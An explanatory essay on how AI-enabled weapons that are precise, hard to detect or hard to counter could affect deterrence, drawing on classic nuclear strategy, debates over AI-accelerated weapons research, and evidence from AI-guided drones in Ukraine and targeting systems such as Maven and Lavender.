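# Could AI-enabled weapons be precise, undetectable and unstoppable at once, and what would that mean for deterrence?

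## What does deterrence need in order to work?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. States practised it with armies and fleets long before 1945, and nuclear powers have since relied on it for much of their security. It could be upset by AI-enabled weapons, which are weapons that AI guides, aims or coordinates, or that AI-assisted research made possible. Some researchers at weapons laboratories, AI companies and think tanks expect AI to produce weapons that hit exactly their intended targets and that nobody can detect coming or stop. How much such weapons would matter depends on what deterrence needs in order to work.

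Most of the theory dates from the first two decades of the nuclear age. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that armed forces had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and that from then on they would exist chiefly to avert them. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) tried to fit deterrence and defence into one framework. Yamashita explains Snyder's distinction in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*: defence reduces an enemy's ability to do harm, while deterrence works on the enemy's intentions. For example, a gun defends when it shoots down a bomber, and it deters when the enemy commander knows about it and so leaves the bomber at home.

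### Punishment and denial

A defender can discourage an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain (deterrence by punishment) or by making the attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces both terms to Snyder.

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling, uses crime to illustrate the difference between punishment and denial. Societies mostly control crime by threatening to jail people afterwards, which is punishment. They could instead rely on walls and armed guards, and a burglar who gave up on seeing the guards would be deterred by denial. The American threat to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked is a military example of punishment. Schelling pointed out that killing a hundred million people would not stop the attack itself, so the threat could work only by dissuading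 the Soviets beforehand. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial*, published in The American Interest in 2015, describes denial as stationing enough force at or near the likely site of an invasion to make victory impossible or very hard. A "tripwire", a small force whose destruction would trigger retaliation elsewhere, may stand on the same border, but it deters by the threat of punishment.

Snyder thought that nobody could draw a perfectly sharp line between punishment and denial, since a strong border army also hurts the invader. Yamashita draws on Snyder's work to compare their weaknesses. Punishment threatens great damage, but the defender is fairly unlikely to carry it out because a nuclear-armed attacker can retaliate. Denial threatens less damage, but the attacker can be nearly sure of meeting it.

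Yamashita also reproduces a formula by Alexander George, another American theorist, for the attacker's calculation. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost of attacking, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer and B is the benefit it hopes to gain. A little algebra turns this into a threshold: p has to exceed B / (B + C + R). If the costs on the left come to nine times the benefit, any probability of retaliation above 10 per cent is enough. If they come to ninety-nine times the benefit, 1 per cent is enough. This is why nuclear threats can work even when they are doubtful. Brodie had made the same point without algebra: a good chance of retaliation suffices, or even a belief that there is a good chance. "The prediction is more important than the fact."

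### What a threat of punishment requires

A threat of punishment can fail because the victim does not know whom to punish, the attacker thinks the threat is a bluff, the attacker does not weigh the consequences, or the attack leaves the victim without the means to retaliate.

Brodie dismissed the worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it as "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He argued that an attack would grow out of grave and open hostility, and that with only two or three great powers in 1946, the victim would know its main rival. That was reasonable for atomic bombs when there were few suspects, but it does not apply to every weapon. The National Academies' *Post-Cold War Conflict Deterrence* (1997) noted that the source of a biological attack may be harder to identify if the attacker delivers it secretly.

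Attribution, meaning establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, matters to the innocent as well. Schelling stressed that a threat must come with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the other side can avoid the pain by complying. A government that expects to be blamed for other people's attacks gains little from its own restraint. Research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters a great deal. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) reviewed the evidence on sanctions and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment shapes people's behavior more than any other factor. These findings concern individuals breaking rules, and governments planning wars may well differ.

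Deterrence depends on belief as well as capability. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, while some of the French doubted that the same troops would defend France. His best illustration comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks safely past the London police with explosives in his jacket and a detonator in his hand. The explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them.

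Governments find it harder than fanatics do to make their threats believable. Schelling's remedy was for them to give up options in advance, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. This has limits when two nuclear powers can each destroy the other. A threat to answer a small provocation with all-out war then becomes harder to believe, which gives each side some freedom to fight at lower levels. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, and it constantly worried NATO in Europe, where Soviet ground forces were stronger.

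Deterrence also depends on the attacker's judgement. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. Even a clear-headed government may attack if the alternative looks worse. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. Soviet leaders who faced a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or who expected an American attack, might sensibly decide that striking first was less risky. George's formula leaves out the losses a government may expect if it does not attack.

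### Second-strike capability

Wohlstetter's main subject was the remaining requirement, that the victim's forces survive. He argued that weapons the enemy can destroy on the ground deter very little. He was responding to the many commentators in the 1950s who assumed that neither side would dare to attack once both had nuclear weapons. To deter a nuclear attack, a country must be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering one, which is called second-strike capability.

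One journalist wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the crater, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

Survival is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must

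- run safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the attack,
- receive a decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory,
- get past the enemy's defences,
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A force has to clear every hurdle. If each missile had an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the missiles would clear all five.

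Nuclear powers protect their weapons from attack mainly by putting them in submarines, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos. A submarine survives because the attacker does not know where it is. A launcher on a truck survives because it moves, so its position in an hour-old satellite picture may be out of date. A silo stays in one known place, but its steel and concrete force the attacker to land a warhead very close and to use at least one warhead on every silo.

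Hardening can greatly increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. Wohlstetter estimated that about five half-megaton weapons, landing on average two miles off their aim points, might kill half the people of a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. If the city had shelters that could resist a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60. An unprotected force is also inexpensive to destroy. A single missile that cost perhaps $16 million could destroy a bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the squadron would cost at least ten times as much as the missiles needed to destroy it.

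Each method has a weak point. Long-distance communication with a submarine may fail if the enemy jams it or destroys the command centres on land. Missiles on public roads raise the risk of accidents and upset the people who live nearby. Silos work only if the attacker's aim is imperfect. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) warned that neither large numbers of hardened missiles nor a smaller number in constant motion would guarantee retaliation, because a country also has to keep a whole system working under attack.

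### Precision, concealment and resistance to countermeasures

The three properties that people expect of AI-enabled weapons bear on different parts of this structure.

**Precision** requires two abilities, finding the right target and hitting it. Both threaten the survival of the victim's forces. Better aim makes silos more vulnerable, and better detection exposes mobile launchers and submarines, which are fragile once the attacker knows where they are. Whether AI could improve either ability enough to permit a disarming nuclear strike depends on sensors and weapon numbers as much as on AI.

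Precision can also help a defender, because a threat of limited damage is easier to believe. In Schelling's example, rioters don't believe a tank crew will fire its guns at them, because the harm would be too great, so the crew can deter them better with a mildly electrified bumper.

**Concealment** can mean that a weapon escapes detection before impact or that its owner escapes attribution afterwards. Either can happen without the other. A bomb in a parked van can go unnoticed until it explodes and still leave evidence that leads to the people who built it, while a drone that many people film as it approaches may carry nothing to show who launched it. If a weapon escapes detection, the victim has no warning and so no chance to get bombers off the ground or leaders to safety. This also undermines denial, since defenders cannot shoot at what they have not noticed. Escaping attribution does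 not weaken the victim's forces, but it leaves them without a known attacker to retaliate against.

Being undetectable can also help a weapon deter, as it does for missile submarines. But a submarine's owner hides only its position. Everyone knows that the submarine exists, and it could not deter them otherwise. *The Future of Conventional Deterrence* lists communication as a component of deterrence, along with capability and credibility. A weapon kept entirely secret can still win a battle, but it cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it.

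**Resistance to countermeasures** means that a weapon can get through even after the defender has detected it. A countermeasure is anything that makes a weapon fail, such as jamming, decoys, armour, interceptors or a software patch. Resistance to them mostly threatens deterrence by denial, because a border force or missile shield deters only while the attacker expects it to work. The effect on deterrence by punishment depends on who has the weapon. An attacker can use it to get past any interceptors guarding the victim's missile fields, but a victim who has it can retaliate with more certainty, because it can penetrate the attacker's defences, the fifth of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

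So a weapon with one of these properties could weaken one requirement without affecting the others, and whether deterrence then fails depends on the stakes. The p in George's formula can be treated as the product of three chances: that the victim's forces survive, that the victim identifies the attacker, and that it goes through with retaliation. With invented values of 90, 90 and 50 per cent, p is about 40 per cent. If the attacker hides its identity so well that the chance of identification falls to 10 per cent, p drops to 4.5 per cent. That is too low to deter an attack when the expected costs are nine times the benefit, but enough when they are ninety-nine times the benefit. On this arithmetic, anonymity would erode deterrence of limited attacks well before it eroded deterrence of nuclear war.

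### AI in the weapon and AI in the laboratory

AI can run inside a weapon or in the network that controls it. For example, onboard AI can steer a weapon in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance) without a radio link. AI can also help researchers in a laboratory find a new material, a better antenna or a flaw in an opponent's software, and the resulting weapon may contain no AI.

AI inside a weapon is limited to the sensors and computing power that the weapon can carry, and opponents can study recovered wreckage for ways to fool the AI. But they cannot deter the weapon itself. Schelling remarked in 1966, about drivers contesting an intersection, that a threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. The people who launch an autonomous weapon can still weigh the consequences, so deterrence has to influence them before launch, after which opponents can only defend against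 the weapon.

Using AI in research raises the older problem of secret invention. In a 1956 book on atomic strategy, Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had worked on military research during the war, judged it fairly safe to disregard the possibility that the military had some hidden device that changed the whole situation. A few pages later, he wrote that it was unlikely anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter pointed out that by 1958 it was widely known that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, which invalidated Blackett's calculations. If AI speeds up invention, governments may face more surprises of this kind, with less time to find a countermeasure.

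Wohlstetter's essay also gives a reason to be wary of announcements of miracle weapons. His colleagues had compared early claims about missiles and aircraft with what happened, and found large errors, almost all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Forecasters had also expected more of a system when they knew less about it.

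## Why do some researchers expect AI to produce such weapons?

People who expect such weapons argue that AI is speeding up the science behind weapons, and that some discovery will sooner or later give its owner a weapon nobody can defend against. Few of them claim to know what that weapon will look like. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and discusses science in general rather than particular weapons, partly because it is often easier to warn of a class of threats than to work out how to create a specific one.

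### The pace of discovery

AI has already outpaced some reasonable forecasts. Generous and colleagues compare its results with what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted from past progress. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, predictions would have matched laboratory measurements in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold nearly did so within a few years. The AI weather model FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a speed-up that better computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their rate of about 2,500 a year.

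So past rates of progress can be a poor guide. But all three cases produced calculations, and weapons are physical objects. Somebody still has to make a predicted compound in a laboratory and test whether it works as tank armour or a stealth coating.

AI may also combine ideas from fields whose researchers rarely work together. Generous and colleagues draw on a study by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of how discoveries depend on who works with whom. Important new materials often require ideas from different specialists. When those specialists were linked only through a chain of several acquaintances, that distance slowed discovery by more than 50 per cent on average, and by over a decade in some cases. An AI model trained on everyone's papers can draw on their ideas without needing these personal connections.

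### The cheap-search argument

Trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem has almost always been too expensive, so laboratories hired the best people they could find and backed a few promising ideas. Generous and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit on attempts where solutions are cheap to check.

These researchers give the example of searching for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, together produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million in salaries. An AI agent system, a set of AI models that plan and carry out work with little supervision, can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so one promising human idea costs as much as 4.8 million machine attempts.

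Whether the machine attempts are a bargain depends on how often they work. The expected cost of one success is

(g + c) / s

where g is the cost of producing a candidate solution, c is the cost of checking it and s is the chance that it works. To take some invented figures, suppose that one in a hundred of the mathematicians' ideas works, and one in a million of the machine's. The mathematicians then spend $144 million per success and the machine spends $300,000. The machine's success rate could fall to about one in 480 million before the mathematicians became the better buy.

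The advantage shrinks quickly when checking costs money. The table below uses the same success rates but adds a cost for checking each candidate, whether it comes from people or a machine.

| Extra cost of checking one candidate | Human team, cost per success | Agent system, cost per success | Break-even success rate for the agents, relative to the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $144 million | $300,000 | 1 in 4.8 million |
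| $1,000 | $144 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| $1 million | $244 million | $1 trillion | 2 in 5 |

Checking an idea with a long computer simulation might cost $1,000, and at that price the human team is already about seven times cheaper than the agents. Checking it with a prototype and some time on a test range might cost $1 million. The agents' ideas would then be worth building only if they were at least about 40 per cent as likely to work as the humans' ideas.

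Generous and colleagues list three military problems whose solutions they consider easy to check: cracking codes, designing shaped charges (explosives formed to focus their force) and identifying undersea vehicles. Only code-cracking clearly fits that description. Some codes can be broken by factorising a large number, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Engineers can simulate a shaped charge, but they eventually have to fire one to test the design, and a new way of identifying undersea vehicles needs trials at sea.

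Simulation helps because engineers can discard most candidates on a computer and build only those that pass. How much it helps depends on how often the simulator is wrong. Suppose one design in a million works, and the simulator wrongly passes one dud in a thousand. Out of a million candidates, about a thousand duds would pass along with the working design, and testing them all at $1 million each would cost about $1 billion.

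The success rate is even more uncertain. The Los Alamos researchers admit that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the attempts are independent, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and three million give 95 per cent. But the attempts may not be independent, because many could be versions of the same bad idea, and some problems have no solution.

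The evidence is mixed on whether AI increases the variety of ideas explored. Generous and colleagues cite research in which agent systems explored a wider range of ideas than small teams can. But The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 Nature paper by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. That finding concerns scientists who use AI, and agents working alone may behave differently.

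A government looking for a new weapon can tolerate a huge number of failures because it needs only one success. Generous and colleagues think it reasonable to guess that adversaries already use AI agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of potential military breakthroughs a week, or soon will, though they give no evidence for the figure. They want the American national laboratories to have a computing facility that could run searches on the same scale. Their own employer would benefit from such a facility, but they are right that nobody can learn the success rate without trying. In November 2025 they acknowledged that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

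### Wonder weapons

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND researcher Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre, drawing on a paper written with RAND colleague Joel Predd, gave the example of a cyber weapon that could disable an enemy's means of striking back. Mitre also asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans.

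The idea depends on the weapon arriving suddenly, because a very good weapon that takes fifteen years to reach the troops gives rivals that long to copy or counter it. Mitre accepted that breakthroughs alone are rarely decisive, and told the senators that military history suggests adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. In a video released with the testimony, Mitre still urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let military personnel experiment with AI.

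Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, are more specific about where a breakthrough might come from. Jason Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two are not independent. The OpenAI paper gives these examples:

| Area | Possible advance | Possible effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and stealth | Coatings that absorb radar and infrared | Aircraft and ships that are harder to detect; doubt about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack |
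| Undersea sensing | Quantum magnetometers and other sensors that do not rely on sound | Missile submarines that an enemy can find |
| Code-breaking | Attacks on today's encryption and on the newer kind meant to resist quantum computers | Lost secrets, faked messages, misperception and escalation |
| Energy storage | Denser batteries for unmanned craft | More capable expendable drones, which strengthen denial but put pressure on deterrent forces |

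Researchers are already working in all four areas, and Pruet and colleagues expect at least some progress in the next few decades. They also note that many of the most important disruptions were unexpected, including the quantum algorithms that can break encryption. This list may therefore omit the most important advances.

These researchers are confident in AI partly because they conclude from its recent history that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. This claim is close to the Los Alamos condition and has the same weakness, which is that success can be slow to measure. A computer can score a game of Go instantly, but to score a radar-absorbing coating, somebody has to make it and test it with a radar.

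The scale of private investment in AI is another reason to take the idea seriously. Pruet and colleagues put American private investment in AI at over $100 billion in 2024, compared with the roughly $140 billion the US Defense Department planned to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. Governments may therefore be able to speed up weapons research with AI that companies have largely paid for.

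The boldest military claims come from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups several of these claims as the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. One of its main sources is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts superhuman hacking, billions of drones and a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

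In this account, such weapons would come only after AI takes over AI research and robots then take over manufacturing. Automated research would make a lead of a few months the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superior ones. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were by the Conquistadors.

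These are forecasts, and they depend heavily on the robot factories. Without them, a superhuman designer would have to rely on ordinary factories to build its weapons, and the enemy would have time to respond. The Aztec comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Spaniards had tens of thousands of local allies and were helped by a smallpox epidemic.

### Results in mathematics and in hardware

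Results in mathematics support much of the cheap-search argument. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. AI also found weaknesses in methods used in cryptography, the field the Los Alamos example comes from. Because a program can check a proof without human judgment, an AI system can make as many failed attempts as its owner can pay for. But the number of attempts may not be the main reason for these results, because the models have also become much better at mathematics. In the formula above, they have raised s as well as lowered g.

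A code-breaking method needs no factory, and its owner can use it as soon as it works. If AI produces a wonder weapon soon, the weapon will most likely be software, although reading an enemy's messages falls far short of destroying its forces.

Progress in hardware has been more modest. Generous and colleagues mention that NASA has begun to use AI in designing complex systems and that the major chip companies have changed how they lay out circuits. Both are improvements in designing things that engineers already knew how to build and test. AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) that work at higher temperatures, which could make magnetic detection of submarines more practical. But Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

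Faster research can shorten a weapons programme only so much, because weapons also have to be tested and manufactured. A ten-year programme might spend three years on research and design, and seven on prototypes, tests, production and training. If AI made the research ten times faster, the programme would still take 7.3 years. To cut the total to one year, AI would also have to make the other stages ten times faster, which is why robot factories matter so much to Aschenbrenner's case. Programmes that consist mostly of software can gain far more, since new guidance software for an existing drone, for example, might need only a few weeks of test flights.

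### Doubts about genius and speed

Some computer scientists question whether AI will speed up science at all. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientific output has grown enormously while progress has stagnated, and that AI could widen the gap. One of their worries, which Pruet and colleagues quote, is that AI may make better predictions from incorrect theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer.

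Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the discovery of radio to illustrate the problem. Maxwell's equations implied the existence of electromagnetic waves that nobody had yet detected. A computer system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly but would never have found radio.

This objection matters more for some weapons than for others. A weapon as new as the atomic bomb was in 1945 may require new physics, while a better stealth coating may require only a thorough search of known physics. AI's mathematical results in 2026 also make it hard to maintain that AI yields more papers but no breakthroughs. One reader, commenting on a repost of the essay titled *How AI could slow scientific progress*, objected that it takes up a different topic instead of answering the AI leaders whose predictions it opens with.

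Political scientists have raised another objection, which would hold even if AI transformed research. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that intelligence can achieve only so much in war, because competent opponents react and avoid being predictable. If a penalty-taker picks a side by tossing a coin, even a very clever goalkeeper will guess wrong half the time.

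Even military plans remembered as brilliant depended partly on luck. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the French and British about where its main attack would come. If their generals had recognised the deception sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German army. In Weisiger's view, a superhuman adviser might have identified the best option, but that option would still have been risky.

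Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jammers and simple netting. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on it would need constant replacements. How fast factories could supply them would then limit what even a very fast AI could do on the battlefield. Weisiger allows that AI might greatly outperform people in cyber operations, though even there it has no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks.

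These arguments work best against the threat of a superhuman general using familiar weapons. They are less convincing against the threat of a new kind of weapon, because countermeasures may take a long time to develop. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and even now no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that decisive leads will be shorter in future, at least in the contest between hiding weapons and finding them, because AI will speed up countermeasures too. It also contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, whose effect was immediate and visible to everyone. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread.

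James Fearon, another political scientist, complains that arguments about wonder weapons get nowhere if people can credit AI with any power the laws of physics permit, because they can then answer every proposed defence with another imaginary power (in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Asking what even a superintelligence could not do is more useful. For example, it could not predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It could forecast an unprecedented event, but nobody would have the data to judge how good the forecast was.

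Fearon also considers what would happen if AI designed a brilliant drone swarm. Somebody would still have to build factories, work out production processes and make a thousand small decisions. The military would then have to make thousands more before it could use the swarm in battle. The people making these decisions want different things and keep information to themselves, and greater intelligence does not remove those obstacles.

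Fearon suggests that the most important military effect of AGI may depend on who can use it to make their defence industry radically more efficient. Aschenbrenner also considers production critical, but he expects robots to handle it, while Fearon sees a political and organisational problem that AI may do little to solve.

### What would count as evidence

Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. Generous and colleagues warn that the lack of public announcements should not reassure anyone, since a country that made a military breakthrough would try to hide it. That is fair, but it also means that the lack of any sign of such a weapon can never count as evidence against their view.

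The large-scale search they recommend would be a better test. A government could set AI agents to work on its military problems and record how many attempts they made, how much the checking cost and how many designs passed physical tests. Regular successes would support the Los Alamos argument. If millions of attempts at something like submarine detection produced nothing that worked at sea, the argument would apply mainly to mathematics and software. Pruet and colleagues also call for large, careful studies, because there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

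The sceptics' arguments imply stricter tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning would require real breakthroughs in understanding, because more papers and more accurate predictions would prove little. In Fearon's view, a design matters militarily only when factories can produce it and troops have practised with it. By Weisiger's argument, the weapon must also keep its advantage after a capable opponent has had time to respond.

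## How precise are AI-enabled weapons now?

AI has made weapons better at hitting what their operators aim at. In Ukraine, drones can now finish an attack on their own after jamming cuts them off from their pilots, and they seem to hit more often than most pilots do when flying by hand. Whether AI has made armies better at choosing targets is much less clear. In February 2026, American guided missiles hit an Iranian school that a US military database still listed as a military site.

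### How a drone steers itself

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link until impact. Enemy jammers can disrupt the link, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends towards its target.

With terminal guidance, a drone doesn't need a link to the pilot for this last stretch. The pilot flies it to the area and selects a target on the screen. Software on board then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that portable Russian jammers cover only about 200 to 300 metres around the equipment they protect, so a drone can lock on from outside that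 range and fly in. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian product whose early versions could take control 400 metres from the target. By summer 2025, it could do so from 2,000 metres.

The basic technique is simple. In a 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described a demonstration by "essentially a guy in his garage", whose software used no sophisticated machine learning. Newer systems can also recognise types of target, such as tanks or trucks, though a person usually still decides what to attack.

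Terminal guidance keeps the drone pointed at whatever object the pilot has locked onto. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. If the pilot mistakes a farmer's van for an army van, the software makes the drone more likely to kill the farmer.

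### Hit rates in Ukraine

The public figures come from interviews, one drone team's records and test flights. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian operators, officials and manufacturers. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, counted one team's results over six months in 2024 and 2025. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, repeats a New York Times figure for drones from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head.

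| Drones | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drones, typical | 10–15% | CSIS, interviews |
| Piloted FPV drones, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS, interviews |
| Piloted FPV drones, one team | 43% of flights; 20–30% if declined missions count as failures | Jajcay, own count |
| Drones with AI guidance | 70–80% | CSIS, interviews |
| Schmidt's AI-guided drones | Over 70% | DroneXL, second-hand |

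Jajcay's figures help explain the gap. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's flights, Ukrainian jamming another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least 3 per cent more. If those flights had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43 / 63, or about 68 per cent, which is close to the rates reported for AI-guided drones. So those rates are plausible, and most of the improvement may come from getting through the jamming rather than from better aim. Ukrainian technicians told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control, which would also fit this explanation.

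The higher figures call for caution, partly because manufacturers have products to sell. A rate that counts only the drones that locked on would also leave out those that crashed or ran out of battery on the way. People also mean different things by a hit. Jajcay counted a flight as successful only if the drone reached the correct target and exploded. In about another 10 per cent of flights, the drone hit but the warhead failed. CSIS reports that AI-guided drones land within a "reasonable" radius, so they will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak point where a strike would destroy it.

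Raising the success rate greatly reduces the number of drones needed. At a success rate of 12.5 per cent, an army needs eight drones per hit on average, and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3. CSIS heard similar figures from the field, where one or two drones are now enough for a task that used to take eight or nine. Jajcay put the cost of a flight at about $500, and one Ukrainian guidance module costs $50 to $100. On those figures, the average cost of a hit falls from about $4,000 to about $800.

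More recent evidence shows that AI guidance has spread, but is less informative about how well it works. In September 2026 seven Ukrainian companies took part in official trials. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that six of the seven companies passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts. This result is compatible with quite a wide range of hit rates, since a drone with a 70 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt would pass 78 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent chance would pass 65 per cent of the time. The pilots were also not under fire, as they might be in combat.

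Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, also reported ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year. This count would rise if the army flew more of these drones, even if the hit rate stayed the same. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. In spring 2026, longer-range drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys in a zone extending about 150 miles behind the front.

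Some of Jajcay's other complaints have little to do with jamming. About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, and few had night vision. Most flights went to targets that another weapon had already hit, and fewer than one in ten did something that no other weapon could do.

### How AI systems propose targets

An FPV pilot chooses a target by looking at it, but staff planning an air campaign against a whole country have to choose thousands of targets from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and old reports. Armies now use AI most heavily for this work. The American system, Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines these sources, suggests and ranks targets, and recommends weapons. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Officers then approve or reject the suggestions.

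Out-of-date records can introduce mistakes before the AI does anything, and the software can also misidentify objects. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today.

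Camouflage still limits how many targets AI can detect. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are hidden. CSIS found that AI can spot some decoys that fool the human eye, but engineers have to keep retraining it on new images as the enemy changes its methods of deception.

The last source of error is human review. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A reviewer who has approved a hundred good suggestions in a row may not check the next one carefully.

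### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system proposes people as targets. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, using clues such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak, it had marked some 37,000 people.

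According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed wide use of the list. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which meant that a strike could kill many civilians even when Lavender had identified a militant correctly.

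The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. Lavender's existence is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence that it influenced particular strikes comes from anonymous testimony.

If the 90 per cent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. The officers said these mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. The length of the list also depended on the score at which the army counted someone as a militant. Lowering that score adds targets, and the system rates these as the least likely to be militants.

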